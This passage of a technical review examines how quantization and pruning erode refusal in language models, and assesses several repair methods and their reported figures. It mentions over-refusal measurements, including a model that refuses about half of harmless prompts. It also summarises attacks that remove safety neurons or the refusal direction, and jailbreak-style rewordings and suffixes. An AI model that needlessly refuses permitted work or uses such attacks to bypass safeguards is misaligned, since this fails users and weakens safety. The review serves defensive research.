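The first is an initial shift. If W holds the original weights and E the rounding errors, the quantized model's weights are W + E. Adapters normally add nothing at first, so fine-tuning begins from a model whose safety may already have changed.

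The second is a distorted optimization path. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, and the gradient at the rounded weights is roughly

gradient at (W + E) ≈ gradient at W + H · E

where H is the curvature, or how fast the gradient itself changes. Suppose one weight has a gradient of 0.10, a curvature of 5 and a rounding error of 0.03. Ignoring the other weights, its gradient becomes 0.10 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.25, so the first training step is two and a half times as large as it should be. Over many steps, the quantized model can end up somewhere quite different.

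The paper's method, explicit-safety quantization-aware fine-tuning (ExSQF), sets the adapters' starting values from the rounding error combined with a projection based on a "safety matrix", instead of starting them at zero. Adapters equal to −E would cancel the error completely, but adapters have far fewer numbers than the layer has weights, so they can generally cancel only part of it. The projection presumably favours the part that matters for safety. After fine-tuning, a refinement step corrects the deviations in the path. SafeLoRA, which Le used, also corrects adapters after training but does not change their starting values.

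The paper reports that ExSQF restored safety better than existing methods, including a safety-aware method that works at full precision, and largely preserved task performance.

Other evidence is mixed on whether quantized models are more vulnerable. In Le's experiment, harmful fine-tuning damaged a quantized Llama-2 no more than the full-precision one. In Chen and colleagues' audit, the quantized models were clearly worse after 10 harmful examples, but not always after 100. Both findings are compatible with the paper's claim if a large amount of harmful data removes most refusals at any precision, hiding a difference that appears with smaller amounts.

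ExSQF is for people who fine-tune a model after quantizing it. It does not help with a 4-bit model that nobody trains further, or with a pruned model.

### Training against small changes in the weights

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, try to make refusal tolerate small weight changes of any kind. They first train a model on safety examples in the usual way, calculating the gradient directly. They then add ten steps of zeroth-order optimization, which estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at two slightly altered versions of the weights:

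g = v · [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β)

θ_new = θ − η · g

Here θ holds the weights, f is the loss on safety examples, v holds one random number per weight, β sets the size of the alteration and η is the step size. Suppose β is 0.001 and the two losses are 0.7004 and 0.7000. Their difference divided by 2β, or 0.002, is 0.2. A weight whose random number is 0.5 then has an estimated gradient of 0.1, and if η is 0.01, the step lowers that weight by 0.001.

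Any one estimate is very rough, because every weight shares the same 0.2. But on average, these steps reduce the mean loss over nearby weights instead of the loss at one exact point, which favours flat regions. For example, two solutions with losses of 0.10 + 50x² and 0.10 + 2x², where x is the distance from the best weight, both have a loss of 0.10 at x = 0. If random changes with a standard deviation of 0.1 move the weight from that point, the mean of x² is 0.01, and the average losses rise to 0.60 and 0.12. Zeroth-order training therefore favours the second solution, while ordinary training favours neither.

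The researchers also prove that a single step narrows the expected gap between the loss at nearby weights and the loss at the model's own weights. The proof assumes that ordinary training has fully converged, which is unlikely after the 100 steps they used.

The table shows the percentage of HarmBench requests that Llama-3-8B fulfilled, according to the benchmark's classifier. For the last three rows, Liu and colleagues restricted the zeroth-order steps to a few layers. In the first of these rows, they chose the layers where noise or quantization raised the safety loss most, and in the other two they used the pruning scores Wanda and SNIP to choose the layers.

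| Version | 16-bit | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights and activations | Noise on weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.7 | 21.0 | 25.7 | 16.7 |
| After 100 ordinary steps | 6.7 | 9.0 | 14.7 | 12.0 |
| Plus 10 zeroth-order steps, all layers | 6.7 | 6.7 | 14.0 | 12.0 |
| Plus 10, most sensitive layers | 7.0 | 9.0 | 12.3 | 10.7 |
| Plus 10, layers chosen with Wanda | 7.0 | 13.7 | 19.3 | 10.7 |
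| Plus 10, layers chosen with SNIP | 7.0 | 11.3 | 16.7 | 10.7 |

Most of the reduction came from the ordinary safety training, which cut the 4-bit model's rate from 21.0% to 9.0%. The zeroth-order steps on all layers then lowered it to 6.7%. The rates suggest a test of 300 requests, so that last improvement is about seven replies. Scoring with Llama Guard 3 and with a list of refusal phrases also showed improvements, of 2.7 and 5.3 points, but on the same build.

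The noise results are a reason for doubt. Zeroth-order training prepares a model for random changes to its weights, yet training all layers this way made no difference under random noise. Training only selected layers lowered the rate to 10.7%, but every selection gave the same result, so the choice of layers cannot explain the gain. At 16 bits, the four refined versions are almost identical in safety and perplexity, but their 4-bit builds range from 6.7% to 13.7%. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence for their way of choosing layers. It could also be luck, because tiny differences in the weights can change how they round, which can change decisions that were already close. Testing several quantized builds of each version would help separate the two explanations.

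A more basic mismatch is that averaging over random changes protects against a typical change, while quantization makes one particular change. In Kaya's experiments, random errors hardly changed refusal on average, but the real rounding errors clearly changed it in two models. The original Llama in this study fits that pattern. Its perplexity rose from 8.3 to 20.8 with noise and only to 9.0 with 4-bit rounding, but rounding made the model fulfil more harmful requests.

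Reducing Qwen2-7B's weights to 4 bits did not make it less safe. The original model fulfilled 29.7% of harmful requests at 16 bits and 27.7% with 4-bit weights. Ordinary safety training lowered the 4-bit rate to 8.7%, and adding the zeroth-order steps lowered it to 7.7%, a difference of three replies. When the activations were also reduced to 4 bits, Qwen's perplexity passed 3,000. The original model's attack success rate was then 0% according to the HarmBench classifier and 100% according to the phrase list, a gap that reflects the measures more than the model's safety.

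The extra steps took 152 seconds after 1,147 seconds of ordinary training, about 13% more, and needed a third of the peak memory because they don't have to trace the loss back through the network. They had almost no effect on general ability, whereas the ordinary stage lowered the 4-bit Llama's average on 11 tasks from 65.3% to 62.7%. Liu and colleagues tested a standard kind of 4-bit build, with 16-bit activations, but no pruned ones. They did not measure over-refusal, which 100 steps of safety training could easily increase.

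### Spreading refusal across more neurons

*Addition by Subtraction* addresses a different weakness, the dependence of refusal on a small set of neurons. The method finds the neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless versions of similar prompts. It then switches off the most important fifth of them and trains the rest of the model with DPO to prefer safe replies. Every 200 steps it switches off another fifth, until the model has to refuse without any of them. At the end it switches them all back on, so the finished model is no smaller than before and has both its old safety neurons and whatever replaced them.

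The training set has only 1,000 preference pairs about safety and, for at least some of the models, 1,000 harmless examples to preserve ordinary behaviour. *Addition by Subtraction* tests four chat models retrained this way. Two of the attacks remove neurons identified as safety neurons in the retrained model, and a third removes the refusal direction. A judge scores the replies from 0 to 1 by how useful they are to someone with a harmful aim. The table also gives the share of harmful requests the models fulfil under ten kinds of rewording, such as slang or appeals to authority, and the share of harmless XSTest prompts they refuse.

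| Model | First neuron attack | Second neuron attack | Direction removed | Reworded requests fulfilled (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 41.6 → 13.2 | 2 → 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48.3 → 17.8 | 5 → 1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53.1 → 33.0 | 4 → 4 |
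| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 68.8 → 27.2 | 3 → 1 |

These are large improvements, and they extend to attacks that the training did not include. When the researchers let the first attack remove three times as many neurons, the scores rose only to between 0.25 and 0.39. But the judge gives a low score to any useless reply, so a model missing so many neurons might score low partly because it had become incoherent. The paper does not test the models' general abilities after the attacks.

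Before any attack, scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning changed little, moving by between −3.7 and +3.0 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, rose by 9 to 14 points.

The low over-refusal figures are less certain than they look. They come from 100 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, and the other 150 were in the training data for at least the two Llama models. XSTest's prompts follow a few recurring patterns, so these models had been trained on questions very similar to the test questions. A different set of harmless prompts would be a fairer test.

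The paper includes a control that separates the effect of removing neurons from that of the extra training. In Gemma, the same preference training without any removal lowered the first attack's score from 0.71 to 0.52, and removing random neurons lowered it to 0.50. Removing all the safety neurons at once lowered it to 0.38, and removing them gradually to 0.23. Extra training therefore accounts for about 40% of the reduction achieved with gradual removal, and most of the rest depends on choosing the right neurons.

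*Addition by Subtraction* tests models against attacks that target safety neurons, but it does not test 4-bit models or models pruned to save memory. Ordinary pruning removes weights that seem unimportant for general text, and the 2:4 pattern removes half of all weights. A model that can still refuse without a few per cent of its neurons may fail to refuse without half its weights.

A wider spread of safety neurons might average out the errors from quantization, though it can't avoid them, because quantization alters nearly every weight. Suppose 4 neurons contribute equally to a refusal margin of 2, and rounding changes each contribution by a random amount with a standard deviation of half its size. The margin then has a standard deviation of 0.5. If 100 neurons share the same margin, with the same relative error in each, the standard deviation falls to 0.1. This averaging works only if the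 errors are independent. Adding neurons gives little protection if rounding pushes many of the contributions in the same direction, as an offset like the one that fits Kaya's results would. Quantizing the four models before and after the training, and giving both versions the same harmful and harmless requests, would show whether the errors are closer to independent or mostly in the same direction.

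## Restoring refusal in pruned models

A developer who has pruned a model can try to repair its refusals without a full round of safety training. A lightly pruned model may need no repair. *Compressed but Compromised?* found, as Hasan and colleagues did, that removing 10% to 30% of the weights made models more resistant to jailbreaks, but heavier compression made them more vulnerable.

### How pruning moves the refusal direction

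Chhabra and Khalili pruned half the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Wanda, and also pruned Llama-2 by magnitude. They compared two sets of calibration data for Wanda. One paired harmful AdvBench requests with Llama-2's refusals, and the other contained only harmless instructions.

Each copy's refusal direction is its average activations for 128 harmful prompts minus those for 128 harmless ones. This difference was computed at every layer and at several token positions, and the direction whose removal suppressed refusal most was kept. The table gives the cosine similarity between each copy's direction and the original model's, and the share of 100 AdvBench requests that each copy fulfilled. The altered-sampling test takes five replies per request.

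| Model and pruning | Similarity | Plain requests (%) | Altered sampling, with template (%) | Altered sampling, no template (%) | Optimized suffix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, original | – | 16 | 0.6 | 27.0 | 9 |
| Wanda, refusal data | 0.35 | 17 | 0.0 | 26.0 | 13 |
| Wanda, harmless data | 0.54 | 17 | 2.2 | 31.6 | 24 |
| Magnitude | 0.34 | 60 | 1.0 | 49.6 | 35 |
| Llama-3, original | – | 1 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 1 |
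| Wanda, refusal data | 0.73 | 1 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 4 |
| Wanda, harmless data | 0.90 | 4 | 11.2 | 12.0 | 13 |

Calibrating Wanda with refusals prevented much of the damage, especially under the suffix attack. For Llama-2, using the chat template made an even bigger difference. The plain requests to Llama-2 were apparently sent without it, which would explain why even the unpruned model fulfilled 16% of them. With the template, no pruned copy fulfilled more than 2.2%.

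Chhabra and Khalili argue that the change in direction explains the loss of safety, but their figures fit this poorly. In both models, calibrating with refusals moved the direction further than calibrating with harmless data did, yet the model lost less safety.

The similarity figures may also exaggerate the change because they often compare directions from different layers or token positions, which the search selects separately for each copy. Only the Llama-3 copy calibrated with harmless data kept the original's layer and position, and its similarity was 0.90.

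### Why quantization barely moves it

The quantized copies had similarities of 0.990 to 0.996. Both quantization methods, LLM.int8 and AWQ, used 8 bits, which introduces very little rounding error. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) simulated quantization of Qwen2.5-1.5B and found a total error equal to 0.6% of the weights' overall size at 8 bits and 10.7% at 4 bits. Setting the smaller half of a layer's weights to zero produces an error of about 27% if the weights are normally distributed.

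The direction moves at 4 bits. Varshney measured a similarity of 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.965 at 4 bits. Directions calculated from two random halves of the prompts in the same 4-bit model had a similarity of 0.980, so noise in the estimates does not explain the whole change. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) reports a similar pattern for other steering directions, with similarities of 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 with NF4.

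Varshney also objects that the published 0.996 is impossible to interpret without the number of prompts behind it. Two estimates of the same direction from different prompts have an expected similarity of about

1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = n · ρ² / d

Here n is the number of prompts of each kind, d is the number of values in an activation, and ρ is the distance between the harmful and harmless averages relative to the spread within each group. Chhabra and Khalili report using 128 prompts of each kind. With n = 128 and Varshney's two estimates of ρ for Llama-2 (61 and 100), the expected similarity is 0.967 or 0.987, respectively. The reported 0.996 is higher than both, so the objection does not overturn the 8-bit result.

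A model can lose refusals even if its refusal direction stays stable. Chhabra and Khalili give no attack success rates for their quantized models, but Kadadekar found the direction almost unchanged in 4-bit builds that had lost many refusals. Kaya, by contrast, found that 4-bit rounding moved a model's activations along the direction without changing its behaviour.

### Amplifying the original direction

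Chhabra and Khalili's repair, Artificially Inducing Refusal Direction (AIRD), takes the refusal direction r from the unpruned model and strengthens it in one layer of the pruned copy. It changes the two weight matrices that write the layer's results back into the activations:

W_new = W + α · r · rᵀ · W

If r has length 1, this multiplies the part of the output along r by 1 + α and leaves the rest unchanged. Chhabra and Khalili set α to 0.02 for the attention matrix and 0.01 for the other, so an output of 5 along r would become 5.10 or 5.05. Such a small change in a single layer would probably not do much, but their formula uses r before it is rescaled to length 1, which multiplies the change by the square of r's original length.

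They report relative reductions in attack success of up to 41%. The next table converts these into rates for Llama-2.

| Llama-2 version | Plain requests (%) | Optimized suffix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, unpruned | 16 | 9 |
| Wanda, refusal data | 17 → 10 | 13 → 11 |
| Wanda, harmless data | 17 → 14 | 24 → 14 |
| Magnitude | 60 → 48 | 35 → 30 |

The largest absolute gains are 10 to 12 points, and the magnitude-pruned copy remains far less safe than the original. With altered sampling and no template, the share of requests it fulfilled rose slightly after the repair, from 49.6% to about 50.8%. The Llama-3 figures are inconsistent, because one copy fulfilled only one plain request out of 100 before the repair, and a count of one cannot fall by the reported 18.4%.

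The two copies pruned with Wanda had barely lost any safety on plain harmful requests, and after AIRD they refused more than the unpruned model. This could indicate over-refusal, but Chhabra and Khalili did not test harmless requests after the repair. Accuracy on five multiple-choice tasks changed by −2.0 to +1.5 points.

Finding the direction takes about 15 minutes on one GPU, and AIRD then takes less than ten seconds. The correction fills in the zeros of the two matrices, but these hold about 1% of Llama-2's weights, so little sparsity is lost.

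### Putting back a few pruned weights

In models that process both images and text, *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* found that pruning rotates and weakens internal features, while quantization leaves the surviving features better aligned with the originals. In *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) pruned six such models with 7 to 11 billion weights each, then restored a tiny number of the removed weights.

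The HSR method first switches off, one at a time, the original model's attention heads (the parallel units within each attention layer) and measures how much the activations for harmful prompts change. It then searches only the few heads with the largest effect for weights to restore.

Within those heads, it ranks every weight twice with the scoring rule that the pruning method uses. One ranking comes from harmful image-and-text prompts paired with refusals, and the other from harmless prompts with ordinary answers. The restored set is

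(top q for safety ∩ top p_max for general use) − top p for general use

where p is the share of weights that pruning kept. At 50% sparsity, p is 50%. With q at 35% and p_max at 70%, the method restores a pruned weight if it is in the top 35% for safety and ranks between 50% and 70% for general use. A weight in the bottom 30% for general use stays at zero, however important it is for safety.

The table shows each model before pruning, after Wanda removed half the weights of its language part, and after the repair. Attack success is the average over two safety tests, judged by Llama Guard 3 Vision. The general score is the average of a multiple-choice test about images and a document-reading test.

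| Model | Attack success (%) | Lost safety recovered (%) | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 6.8 → 22.2 → 16.8 | 35 | 85.9 → 76.1 → 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.9 → 14.5 → 11.0 | 27 | 90.8 → 88.6 → 88.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 14.7 → 17.6 → 14.6 | 104 | 70.2 → 65.2 → 64.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 15.3 → 18.1 → 17.1 | 37 | 71.1 → 65.0 → 64.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 | 12.9 → 17.7 → 17.0 | 15 | 75.9 → 70.7 → 70.5 |
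| Llama-3.2-Vision | 2.7 → 9.0 → 7.9 | 17 | 76.4 → 67.4 → 65.5 |

The repair restored between about 2 and 180 of every million pruned weights, so it uses almost no extra memory. In Qwen2-VL, it restored only five or six thousand weights and led to 53 fewer unsafe replies out of 968, a convincing improvement. In LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3, the difference was seven replies, which could be due to chance.

The full recovery in LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral resulted partly from tuning. Li and colleagues tried several values of q on the same safety tests and reported the best one. With q at 50% instead of 35%, the model recovered only about half of its lost safety.

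Recovery in Qwen2-VL also depended on sparsity.

| Sparsity | Attack success (%) | Lost safety recovered (%) | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10.7 → 10.0 | 17 | 82.8 → 82.7 |
| 50% | 22.2 → 16.8 | 35 | 76.1 → 77.3 |
| 60% | 27.1 → 25.6 | 7 | 48.2 → 63.4 |

Li and colleagues suggest that there is little to repair at 40% sparsity and too much damage at 60%. Surprisingly, restoring so few weights raised the general score by 15 points at 60%. A model that badly damaged may respond strongly to almost any small edit, and Li and colleagues did not compare their selection with an equal number of randomly chosen weights. They did compare HSR with restoring the selected heads in full, which for Qwen2.5-VL took 650 times as many weights and gave two more unsafe replies out of 500.

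The pruning method mattered more than the repair. Qwen2.5-VL pruned to 50% with SparseGPT had an attack success rate of 3.1% before repair and 2.7% after, compared with 11.0% for the repaired Wanda-pruned model. SparseGPT's general score was about 1.3 points lower.

HSR recovered about a fifth of the lost safety in the two Qwen models under the 2:4 pattern. But every restored weight adds a third nonzero value to a group of four, which breaks the pattern the hardware relies on, so a program would have to store and process those weights separately.

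There is much less evidence for text-only models. After Wanda pruning at 50%, HSR lowered the number of AdvBench requests fulfilled, out of 100, from 6 to 4 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23 to 19 for Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on a yes-or-no reading test fell by 0.8 and 1.4 points, respectively. None of these tests measured over-refusal.

### Choosing what to skip for each prompt

AIRD and HSR edit a pruned model once. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio et al., 2025) introduces Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning (AAPP), which instead keeps all the model's weights and skips some of them as the model runs. AAPP builds on Probe Pruning, which runs a small sample of the input a few layers ahead to estimate which channels matter for that input, then leaves the other channels out of the full calculation.

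AAPP adds a detector. It converts the activity of the channels into a distribution p and compares p with stored distributions from harmful and harmless prompts. The detector should fire when

KL(p ‖ harmless) − KL(p ‖ harmful) ≥ τ

because a smaller divergence means a closer match. (The paper prints the two terms the other way round, which would make the detector fire on prompts that look harmless. Its description of the method makes clear that this is a mistake.)

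Suppose a layer has 100 channels and the pruning ratio is 30%, so the program keeps 70. If the detector does not fire, the program keeps the 70 with the highest ordinary scores. If the detector fires, the program first reserves 30 places for the channels that were most active on the stored harmful prompts, then fills the other 40 with the remaining channels that have the highest ordinary scores. The amount of computation is the same either way.

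When pruned with AAPP at a 30% ratio, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 57% of prompts from WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak-style prompts. It refused 38% with plain Probe Pruning and 32% with random pruning. Patel and colleagues report only relative gains for the other two models. With AAPP, Qwen2.5-14B's refusal rate was 37% higher than with Probe Pruning and 61% higher than with random pruning. Gemma-3-12B's was 13% and 48% higher, respectively.

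With AAPP, Llama-2 needed about 10.3 billion operations per token to reach a refusal rate of 50%, roughly a fifth fewer than the full model, which needs about 13 billion at two operations per weight. Plain Probe Pruning needed more computation for the same refusal rate. These figures are estimated operation counts, not measured speeds. AAPP does not reduce the memory needed for weights, because any channel may be needed for the next prompt, so it does not help a model fit on a phone.

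If the detector misses a harmful prompt, the model gets ordinary Probe Pruning without the extra protection. A false alarm fills up to 30 places with channels that may be of little use for the prompt, which could lower the quality of the answer or encourage a needless refusal, though it does not force one. Patel and colleagues do not report how often either error occurs. They processed prompts in batches of 20, and if the detector examines a whole batch at once, it could miss one harmful prompt among 19 harmless ones.

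The stored distributions and the test prompts both come from WildJailbreak, so the detector may work less well on other kinds of attack. Patel and colleagues compared each pruned model's refusals with those of the unpruned model. At the 30% ratio, accuracy on this measure rose from 62.4% to 74.1% for Llama-2 and from 82.0% to 85.8% for Qwen, although their text gives different figures for Llama-2. The score combines missed and needless refusals, so it does not show the over-refusal rate. Patel and colleagues did not test performance on ordinary tasks.

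### Requirements and small models

All three repairs need the original model in some form, and none was tested on a model small enough for a typical phone. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* covers models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights, but its repair is a short round of retraining after whole layers are removed.

| Repair | Use of the original model | Example prompts | Detector | Weights (billions) | Over-refusal |
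|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRD | Supplies the refusal direction | 160 harmful, 160 harmless | No | 7–8 | Not measured |
| HSR | Supplies the restored weights | Usually 128 harmful with refusals, 128 harmless | No | 7–11 | Not measured |
| AAPP | Stays in memory in full | Harmful, harmless and general text | Yes | 7–14 | Not reported separately |
| Retraining | Writes the training answers | Up to 1,000 for each of six skills | No | 1.2–1.7 | Measured |

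The retraining used about a million tokens of prompts and answers, with the answers written by the unpruned model. Its effect on refusal depended on the mix of examples. Before pruning, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe prompts and about half of the harmless XSTest prompts. Retraining on an equal mix that included safety examples restored the high refusal rate on harmless prompts, to 59%. After retraining on a mix without safety examples, the model refused 6% of harmless prompts but only 50% of unsafe ones.

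A combined score can hide this difference. The average of the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered is 73% for the original Qwen and 72% for the copy retrained without safety examples, although one model is far more cautious than the other.

Other abilities recovered unevenly. Pruning had almost destroyed the four models' ability to call software tools, but with the equal mix they regained 54% to 97% of their original scores. In school mathematics they regained only 15% to 38%, which rose to 29% to 58% after more than four times as much retraining.
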